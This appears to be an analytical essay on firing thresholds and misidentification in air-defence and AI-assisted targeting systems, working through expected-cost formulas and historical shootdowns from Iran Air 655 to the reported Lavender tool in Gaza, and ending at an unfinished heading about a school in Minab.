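The reliability of a detector's alarms depends on both its accuracy and the share of objects that are hostile. If half of the objects are hostile, as they might be during a mass missile attack, a detector with 99% accuracy raises alarms that are right 99% of the time. If one object in ten is hostile, its alarms are right about 92% of the time. When hostile objects are very rare, alarms from the same detector may deserve very little trust.

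Screening a whole population causes the same problem even when the error rate is tiny. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) works through an example in which software checks 1,000 attributes of each person and raises an alert when 15 of them match a suspicious pattern. An innocent person matches five by chance on average and has only about a 0.02% chance of triggering an alert, but screening a city of a million innocent people would still produce around 226 false alerts.

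When the American Patriot air-defence system operated in Iraq in 2003, enemy missiles were very rare compared with friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot units also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents. That is an error rate of about 0.005% of coalition flights, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the two incidents at 18% of Patriot's engagements.

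### Deriving the threshold

Whether to fire on an alarm that is right 9% of the time depends on how bad each error would be. C_wrong is the harm from firing at something harmless, C_miss is the harm from letting a real attacker through, and p is the probability that the object is hostile.

If the weapon fires, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C_wrong, because firing is a mistake only when the object is harmless. If the weapon holds fire, the expected harm is p × C_miss. Firing does less harm on average when

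(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives

C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_miss)

and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%, an example that *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses.

This is a standard result in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent. The formula also resembles the inequality that Schmitt and Schauss proposed for attacks under the law of war, but uses the loss that firing prevents instead of the target's military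 value.

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. If planners count a ship's survival as a gain from firing and its loss as a cost of holding fire, they count the ship twice. This doubles C_miss and lowers a threshold that should have been 50% to 33%, even though nobody decided to accept more risk to other people's aircraft.

### Counting bystanders at one twentieth

Suppose each wrong shot kills one bystander and each miss kills one soldier. If the commander gives both deaths the same weight, the threshold is 50%, and the weapon does not fire on the 9% alarm. If the commander instead counts a bystander's death as one twentieth of a soldier's, C_wrong falls from 1 to 0.05. The threshold is then 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8%, so the weapon fires on the same alarm.

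Over the 10,000 objects in the example, the two policies lead to these results:

| | Equal weight (threshold 50%) | Bystanders at one twentieth (threshold 4.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among soldiers | 10 | 0.1 |
| Deaths among bystanders | 0 | 99.9 |
| All deaths | 10 | 100 |
| Harm as the commander counts it | 10 | 5.1 |

The detector, the objects and the number of attackers are the same in both columns, so the discount alone moved the danger from the soldiers to the bystanders. This is a risk transfer, a choice that protects one group by endangering another. The discount also made the total harm ten times greater, although by the commander's own count the harm fell by about half.

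A better sensor would reduce bystander deaths without making the soldiers less safe. If the detector were wrong about only one harmless object in 1,000, an alarm would be right about half the time, and firing on every alarm would kill about 10 bystanders instead of 100.

In this example, the weapon fires at any weight below about one tenth, so the discount need not be as steep as one twentieth. A planner can also apply a discount without writing it down. Forgetting the people under the flight path gives them a weight of zero, and the formula then permits firing at any object with any chance of being hostile.

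An outsider would find it hard to spot any of this from the weapon's settings because, as Elkan shows, the weights given to a wrong shot and a miss affect the decision only through a single number. A threshold of 4.8% could mean that the designers counted each bystander as one twentieth of a person, or that they valued everyone equally and expected a miss to kill 20 times as many people as a wrong shot. An inspector would need to see how both weights were estimated to know which.

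The formula can't be used to settle the moral question of whether an army may ever discount bystanders. Haque's minimum standard of evidence would rule out a 4.8% threshold however the designers arrived at it.

### The case for a low threshold

The best argument for a low threshold is that when a system guarding a city misses an attack, most of the people killed are civilians. This argument holds even if every life counts equally. Suppose that a miss would kill 50 residents and a wrong shot would kill the two people in a light aircraft. The threshold is then 2/52, or 3.8%. With the detector from the earlier example, holding fire on every alarm would lead to 500 deaths, and firing on every alarm would lead to about 205. A commander who insisted on 50% certainty would spare the people in the aircraft but let a larger number of equally innocent people on the ground die.

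I think this argument works for the case it describes, but it doesn't support one low threshold for everything in the sky. If the object might be an airliner with 150 people on board, the threshold rises to 150/200, or 75%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that when the consequences of misclassification vary by case, each case can have its own threshold. An air-defence system would then need some estimate of what it would hit if it were wrong.

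In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or killed anyone in the coalition. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But it considered this approach poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

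### Harm from the weapon and harm from the threat

Civilian safety engineers usually try to make a machine as harmless as they reasonably can, but an air-defence missile that could not harm anything would be useless. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, adapt methods from the safety engineering of self-driving cars to this problem. They separate three kinds of risk:

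- unintended harm that the defence system causes, such as falling debris or a launch nobody ordered
- intended harm to an object that poses a threat
- harm that the external threat causes

Designers should reduce unintended harm as they would for a civilian machine. Intended harm is a matter for military decisions and the law of war. For the external threat, Braun and colleagues compare a city that has the air-defence system with the same city without it. Nothing would stop an incoming missile without the system. The system makes the missile less dangerous, but may itself become a target or contribute to escalation.

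Shooting down an airliner seems to count as unintended harm under their definitions, because an airliner poses no threat, though they don't discuss misidentified aircraft. If so, the firing threshold sets how much unintended harm an army will accept to reduce harm from the external threat.

Falling debris also changes the formula. If D is the expected harm to people on the ground from a correct interception, the threshold becomes C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss − D). When C_wrong and C_miss are equal and debris does a fifth as much harm as a miss, the threshold rises from 50% to about 56%. If the debris would do as much harm as the missile, there is no reason to fire.

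A more serious difficulty is that the harm from an external threat is "extremely hard to calculate", since it depends on what an adversary will do. An army can count the dead and the damage after a false alarm, but it can only estimate the harm from an attack that never happened. If it overstates the harm from a miss fivefold, it will lower its threshold from 50% to 17%, and it may never find out that it was wrong.

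Braun and colleagues recognize that a good overall balance can hide unacceptable results in particular conditions, a problem known as "risk subsidy". They argue that their comparison avoids an unfair redistribution because it weighs benefits and collateral damage within the same scenario. But a transfer can be unfair even within one scenario. In the example above, nearly all the benefit goes to the soldiers, while nearly all the harm falls on the bystanders. A comparison would have to list the harm to each group separately to show this.

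### When the probability itself is wrong

In the example so far, we have assumed that p is correct. A system's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. If the scores are overconfident, a weapon can fire only when p meets its threshold and still fire far too often.

The US Air Force found this problem when it tested an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. On that data it was right only about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. If a weapon had used those scores, even an 80% threshold would have let it fire, and roughly three shots in four would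 have been mistakes. Simpson blamed the training data. Militaries have few pictures of enemy missiles from unusual angles and can't easily collect more.

Other figures also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on conditions. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven, the US military's AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved since then. Setting a threshold also requires knowing how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

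A change in the base rate can make the scores wrong even if every object looks exactly as it did in training. Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples, because hostile ones are rare in real data. The alarm from the earlier example is right 99% of the time in that balanced set. Elkan gives a formula for converting such a score to a new base rate. If one object in 1,000 is hostile, a score of 99% becomes 9%, so an operator may see "99%" on the display when about ten in eleven such alarms are false.

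This conversion is easy if the base rate is known. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes a related point about medical predictions, that users of a calibrated system can adjust the threshold when the base rate or the seriousness of each kind of error changes. A hospital can count how many of its patients have a disease, but an air-defence crew has to guess how many of the next hundred aircraft will be hostile, and that number may change overnight. The conversion also works only if nothing but the base rate has changed, so it could not have fixed the Air Force program, whose images had changed as well.

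### Opponents who know the threshold

Unlike weather, an enemy tries to fool a radar. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes spoofing, in which an enemy sends the system false data, from "behavioral hacking", in which the enemy works out how the system predictably reacts and exploits it.

An attacker might imitate a harmless aircraft closely enough to stay below the threshold, or send cheap decoys that rise above it so that the defender wastes missiles. He might even want the weapon to kill civilians, because the outrage would help him. Raising the threshold helps against decoys and provocations but makes disguise easier, while lowering it does the opposite. In either case p is no longer fixed, since the enemy can change it after learning how the weapon works.

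A mistake can also do far more harm than killing the people in the aircraft. CNAS considers an armed autonomous drone that is patrolling during a crisis and might attack a genuine enemy radar its operators did not want to attack. The drone would have identified the radar correctly, but the attack could still start a war. A threshold based only on the risk to people near the target does not account for everyone who would suffer in that war.

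### The same mistake across a fleet

The threshold formula deals with one decision at a time, and an average can hide how mistakes cluster. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 0.1% chance of wrongly firing in some situation, and their errors are independent, about one of them will fire. If 1,000 weapons with identical software each have the same 0.1% chance, but a flaw affects all of them together, then 999 times out of 1,000 none will fire, and the remaining time all 1,000 will. The average is one wrong shot in both cases.

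Weapons that run the same software can all make the same mistake. CNAS regards this as a key difference between people and machines, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. A commentary in Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about weapons that share an AI model. But people who receive the same bad intelligence can also make the same mistake, as the soldiers in Gibraltar did. Shared software has the advantage that a single correction can fix every copy, although this doesn't help the people hit before somebody finds the flaw.

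The number of mistakes also grows with the number of decisions. CNAS compares the HARM, an American missile that homes in on a known radar and flies for about four and a half minutes, with the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Even with the same seeker and the same error rate per object, the Harpy would be more likely to mistake something harmless for a target during its flight.

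A modern war can involve thousands of decisions to strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 campaign against Iran, by the White House's count, and that Maven helped select them. People were supposed to review these strikes, and most were probably not responses to an imminent attack. Their error rate is unknown, but a rate of 1% would mean more than 130 wrong targets. If an army halves its error rate but uses wider permissions to fire three times as often, it will make 50% more mistakes.

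### The value of waiting

The formula also assumes that the weapon must either fire now or never. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticizes ordinary cost-based methods for forcing a decision in every case, without the option to abstain when the evidence is poor. For a weapon, abstaining usually means taking another look or asking a person.

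Suppose the system checks each of its 109.8 alarms with a second detector that is also 99% accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. The second detector would confirm 9.8 of the 9.9 real attackers but only one of the 99.9 harmless objects. A confirmed alarm would be right about 91% of the time, which is high enough for the weapon to fire even with a 50% threshold. Wrong shots would fall from about 100 to one, and missed attackers would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2.

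Real attackers get closer during the delay, and some may strike before the second look is finished. In this example, a commander who counts bystanders and soldiers equally should wait even if most of the attackers would get through, because without a second look that commander would not fire at all. A commander who counts a bystander as one twentieth of a soldier should also wait, unless the delay would let about half of the attackers through. A second look protects the soldiers almost as well as firing at once, so even a commander who cares very little about bystanders has a selfish reason to use whatever time there is.

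These numbers depend heavily on the second check being independent of the first. If an odd echo caused the first error, a second reading from the same radar a few seconds later will probably repeat it. A radio call or a check of the civilian flight schedule is more useful because it can provide information the radar can't.

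## How do defensive weapons judge an approaching object, and what happened when they were wrong?

Air-defence crews first sort objects by how they move, because making radio calls and checking flight schedules take time. A radar repeatedly measures an object's distance and direction, and software works out its speed, course and altitude from the changes. An object flying just above the sea towards a ship at nearly the speed of sound is probably a missile, while one climbing steadily along an airway is probably an airliner.

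Crews can also query an aircraft's transponder, a radio that automatically answers a coded signal. Armed forces call this exchange identification friend or foe (IFF). Some reply codes are only for military aircraft, others are for any aircraft, and the most secure are encrypted. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but getting no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a missile doesn't reply and neither does a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

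### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun's computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn to hit the ship. It does not check for a transponder reply, so the crew has to protect friendly aircraft by changing the gun's mode.

Standby and automatic mode can each be the wrong choice. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. In 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to decoy missiles. The gun shot at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds, though nobody died.

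Aegis is a larger system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a ship's officers set rules for Aegis in advance. A rule might cover objects that approach from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain altitude. The officers also choose whether Aegis may fire by itself on an object that fits a rule or must wait for a person to decide.

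Patriot, the US Army's equivalent on land, classifies each object as an aircraft or a type of missile and shows the operators an icon for it. It can also predict where a missile will land, according to MIT Technology Review. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, a military spokesperson told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). The zones that officers draw on a map therefore help determine what Patriot fires at.

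Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes for large raids, but crews can quickly take back control, as CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) explains.

All these settings are permissions to use force, even though they look like technical details. If a technician widens the range of speeds that Phalanx accepts, the gun may fire at more kinds of object, although no commander has issued a new order.

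### Hold, tight and free

Commanders also give air-defence crews one of three standing orders, known as weapons control statuses:

| Order | What the crew may fire on | An aircraft nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Targets they must shoot in self-defence or on a direct order | The crew leaves it alone unless it seems to be attacking or a superior orders the shot |
| Weapons tight | Targets they have identified as hostile | The crew leaves it alone until they identify it as hostile |
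| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

A change from "tight" to "free" lets a crew shoot down an unidentified aircraft that it previously had to leave alone, even if the aircraft's behavior and the radar data are the same. This lowers the firing threshold for unknown objects without anyone stating a number. Commanders can limit the risk by giving different orders for different areas or types of target, such as "free" for ballistic missiles and "hold" for aircraft.

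Crews keep the right of self-defence under all three orders, so even "hold" protects an aircraft only as long as neither the crew nor its software misidentifies it as an attacker.

### Iran Air Flight 655

In 1988 American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After the attack on the Stark, US commanders had stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 3 July the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people on board. Airliners and military jets shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

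The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's recorded radar and transponder data with the crew's reports. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its airway, about three nautical miles from the centre line. Its transponder sent only the ordinary code that the control tower had given it. Several of the ship's crew nevertheless believed it was an F-14 descending towards them.

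The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a stray signal. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the device he used to read transponder replies did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the device kept reading signals from near the airfield, where it probably picked up a military code from a parked aircraft. The operator announced a possible F-14, and others repeated it.

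Shortly before the ship fired, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The ship's large screens could not show altitude, and the officer advising the captain on air threats did not check it on the console in front of him.

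The crew also had evidence against the theory. One officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was an airliner. The captain of the Sides judged it harmless even if it was an F-14, partly because that fighter had limited ability to attack ships.

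The Vincennes sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and the crew took the silence as a bad sign. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. They also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Soldiers at checkpoints likewise took it as a bad sign when drivers did not stop.

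Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to shoot at 20 nautical miles but waited because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. When the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute left. He fired two missiles, killing everyone on the airliner.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which mistake mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have left the aircraft marked "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

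Crowe meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also a serious criticism of the rule. If he was right, the crew could have read every instrument correctly and still killed 290 people, because an unknown aircraft heading for the ship counted as an enemy until somebody proved otherwise. The crew's recent experience probably made that assumption feel safe. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in one week that July.

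Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found no negligence. He proposed telling Iran that US ships would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 had clearance for 14,000 feet, so later flights like it would have had to change their route or accept the risk. Crist rejected the proposal because the United States was already pursuing the matter through the UN's civil aviation agency. The Navy was also judging its own conduct. The Vincennes had told the airliner that the ship was in international waters, but Crowe conceded in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters.

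### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no orders to shoot down aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet under the self-defence rule, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the jet came to look like a missile. As the jet descended towards its base, its speed and path matched Patriot's stored description of an anti-radiation missile. That description was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have.

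A transponder reply would have prevented the shot, but the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave the crew no warning. The Patriot battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators also lacked full information about the aircraft around them.

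The crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the jet's classification to its destruction, but that may include the missile's launch and flight. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that the crew were newly trained and were watching up to 50 objects. The army had taught them to react quickly but had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The British board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

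Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

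It is unclear whether anybody meant to fire at that moment. According to the military's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre thought it had to launch quickly and ordered a battery to "launch status". In Scharre's account, the officer in charge wanted only to get the launchers ready, as a step before deciding to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, which already allowed the software to fire, so the missiles left as soon as the launchers were ready.

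DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that the crew who hit the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. The British board blamed the rules, which were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had misclassified it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued that a system that confused aircraft with missiles needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement", because almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British.

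Better identification technology might also have helped. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, and that exercises had shown the problem long before the war. Patriot crews were also at risk from mistaken identity. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

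On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for retaliation. A few hours later, with civilian flights still operating, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's Civil Aviation Organization found in its 2021 final report that the unit had moved its mobile missile launcher and failed to realign it properly with north, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. The radar detected a real aircraft, but the display showed it in the wrong direction. The airliner was flying away from the airport, but the operator thought it was approaching Tehran from the southwest.

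The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. About 20 seconds later he fired without permission, and he fired again about half a minute after that. The unit's procedures required him to hold fire if he could not reach the centre. Obeying this strict rule would have saved the airliner, but that depended entirely on the operator, because the launcher could fire without the centre's approval.

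The account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It criticized Iran for blaming low-ranking personnel, for leaving the airspace open, and for offering too little evidence for its explanation.

### Machine error and human error

The Aegis data on the Vincennes was mostly correct. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on it, he might not have fired. CNAS attributes the shootdown to the commanders' "cognitive overload" and argues that better automation for combining the data might have prevented it. This is a strong argument for displays that show a commander when a spoken report contradicts the radar.

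It is a weaker argument for letting Aegis fire by itself. Crowe noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. An automatic system would have detected that Flight 655 was climbing, but it would still have needed a rule for an unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and did not respond to warnings. If the officers had written Crowe's assumption into that rule, the system would have fired too.

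Human and machine error are harder to separate in the Tornado case. The software correctly found that the jet matched the description it had been given, but people had made that description too broad. The transponder failure was a machine error. The operators were wrong to trust the result, but the army had trained them to do so. In the case of Flight 752, people made both decisive errors by misaligning the launcher and firing without permission.

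A clearer example of machine error came in February 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) traced the failure to a tiny rounding error in how the software counted time. After about 100 hours of continuous operation, the clock was wrong by a third of a second, so the radar looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from the right place. The screen showed no missile, so operators could not have noticed the error there.

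### How often the systems succeed

Defensive weapons also stop real attacks, but the figures for how often they succeed vary in quality. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded against most of the Scuds it engaged. The GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The others may have succeeded too, but the evidence was too weak to show it.

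The evidence from 2003 is much better. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. These missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, so they were easier to hit.

Defensive weapons have also had more recent successes. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. Three months later Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and the Israeli military reported that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. That figure comes from the defender, and several ballistic missiles reached an Israeli air base, but the damage was small for such a large attack.

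Interception rates leave out false alarms, and armies rarely publish how many harmless aircraft a system tracked or how often it came close to shooting one down.

### Recent mistakes

Modern systems still make the same kinds of error. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, after mistaking the jets for anti-ship missiles. The ship had recently defended itself against drones and missiles from Yemen. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived.

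Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command. All six crew members survived. Kuwait was under attack from Iranian missiles and drones, so its forces had good reason to expect hostile objects, but many allied jets were also in the same airspace, as they had been in 2003.

Anti-drone weapons have brought the problem to civilian airspace in the United States. On 10 February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for ten days, then reopened it within hours. The government blamed an incursion by Mexican cartel drones. News reports citing unnamed officials said instead that border officers had used a military anti-drone laser before the FAA was satisfied that it was safe for passing aircraft. According to those reports, at least one target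 the officers took for a drone was a party balloon. Later that month, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser to shoot down a US border agency drone near Fort Hancock, Texas.

Nobody was hurt in either case. But the laser can endanger an airliner beyond the balloon, even when the target is correctly identified. So a very low threshold for firing may not be justified, even though shooting down a balloon by mistake does almost no harm in itself.

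### Why automatic fire is more acceptable against missiles

Speed, the usual justification for automatic fire against missiles, only partly explains why people accept it. Rogers also had very little time, yet few people would say a computer should have made his decision. Once a missile is correctly identified, there is little left to predict, and it has nobody on board, so the main danger in destroying it comes from debris and stray rounds. An aircraft may carry hundreds of people, and its pilot may mean no harm.

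The risk of a mistake also depends on where a weapon is used. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American Cold War sea mine that could detect a submarine and release a torpedo at it without human approval. The risk of a mistake was very low because there were no civilians under the sea, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, would have searched a wide area of land for missile launchers. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials thought the risk of hitting something else was too high.

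These are good reasons to allow automatic fire against missiles, but they hold only if the system can tell a missile from an aircraft. A rule that permits automatic fire only against missiles does not protect a jet that the software has labelled a missile, as happened to the Tornado and the F/A-18. An army that wants to keep the speed of automatic fire therefore has to protect aircraft in ways that don't depend on that label, such as setting safe corridors where the weapon may not fire, or switching out of automatic mode when no missile attack is under way.

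## What changes when the predicted threat is a person?

A person can turn back or surrender, which makes him harder to predict than a missile. A fighter without a uniform also walks, drives and makes phone calls much like his civilian neighbours.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. It argues that in wars between regular armies, software can often tell them apart by recognizing uniforms. But it concedes that in wars against irregular fighters, neither people nor machines can do so reliably while no fighting is going on. Civilians in such wars may carry the same rifles as the fighters, and a lookout or a man directing mortar fire by phone may carry no weapon. Since the law treats a person of doubtful status as a civilian, the article argues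 that soldiers and machines must often hold fire until somebody acts violently. They would then be acting on an observation instead of a prediction, but soldiers would lose the head start that the American hostile-intent rule gives them.

Software that predicts who is a fighter is also hard to test. Engineers can test a radar by firing missiles past it, because they know which objects are missiles. With people, the answers used to train the software are usually intelligence officers' judgements. If an officer wrongly recorded a man as a fighter, the software is trained on the mistake, and if it repeats the mistake, a test against the same records will count that as correct. Even a correct record can go out of date, for example if the man has since left the armed group.

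### Suggesting a target and striking one

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, which help people analyse intelligence and may nominate targets. If software suggests a name, an officer approves it and a pilot drops the bomb, no autonomous weapon is involved, even if the officer read the file carelessly.

Decision-support software leaves an officer a chance to find a mistake before anyone fires, which an autonomous weapon may not. But that chance is of little use if the officer has no time, no access to the evidence or no real freedom to refuse.

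### Signature strikes

The United States was killing people for fitting a pattern before software could suggest targets by name. In 2008 the CIA began "signature strikes" in Pakistan, drone attacks on people whose identities it often did not know but whose behaviour resembled that of militants. Analysts watched from the air for signs such as armed men training together or driving to a known militant compound.

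The New York Times reported in 2012 that some State Department officials found the criteria too loose. They joked that the CIA saw "three guys doing jumping jacks" and concluded it had found a terrorist training camp. According to the same report, the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Any signature would look accurate under that rule, because most mistakes would be recorded as successes.

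In March 2011 a strike at Datta Khel in north-western Pakistan killed about 40 people at a meeting. Pakistani officials and residents said that most were elders and other local men settling a dispute over a mine, while American officials insisted that they were militants. Many civilians in the region own rifles, so a gathering of men, some of them armed, could be a civilian meeting or a militant one.

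A pattern can also correctly indicate that militants are present without showing who is with them. In January 2015, a strike on an al-Qaeda compound killed two aid workers the group was holding hostage, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of them. More hours might not have helped, since a drone camera can't see a prisoner who stays indoors.

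Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA when the strikes began, argued in 2016 that they were based on many lines of evidence gathered over a long period. This is a fair reply to the idea that analysts acted on a single glimpse of some men exercising, but outsiders can't check it because the government has not published the files.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli military had used an AI tool to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants (Abraham, 2024). At one point its list included as many as 37,000 people. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the officers' account, the tool scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. Its training data included some civil defence workers, so it may have learned to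 treat signs of rescue work as signs of militancy.

The officers said that the tool was wrong in about 10% of cases. This probably means that one in ten of the people it marked should not have been on the list. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were there by mistake. The figure can't be the share of Gaza's civilians who were wrongly marked, because one in ten of about two million civilians would be some 200,000 people, far more than the list held.

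One source in the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024) said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check could show that the software had marked a woman, but not that a man it had marked was a teacher or rescue worker.

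The Israeli military rejected this description. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the military said that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and that analysts must independently verify each target. In a response to The Guardian, reprinted in part in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that Lavender was a list of people whom forces could attack.

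That response confirms that Lavender exists and holds information about suspected militants. UPI (2024) reports that a military spokesman also defended using it to collect and analyse information. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli colonel had described a tool that found "dangerous people" by comparing them with known militants. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial.

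The 10% error rate and the 20-second reviews still rest on Abraham's unnamed sources, and Fortune could not verify them. The Guardian carried the same officers' accounts, so its report is not independent confirmation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. It still argues that the evidence points to a force more interested in speed than accuracy. Much of the dispute is about how officers used the list, and a database can become a target list if its users stop checking its entries.

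### The school in Minab

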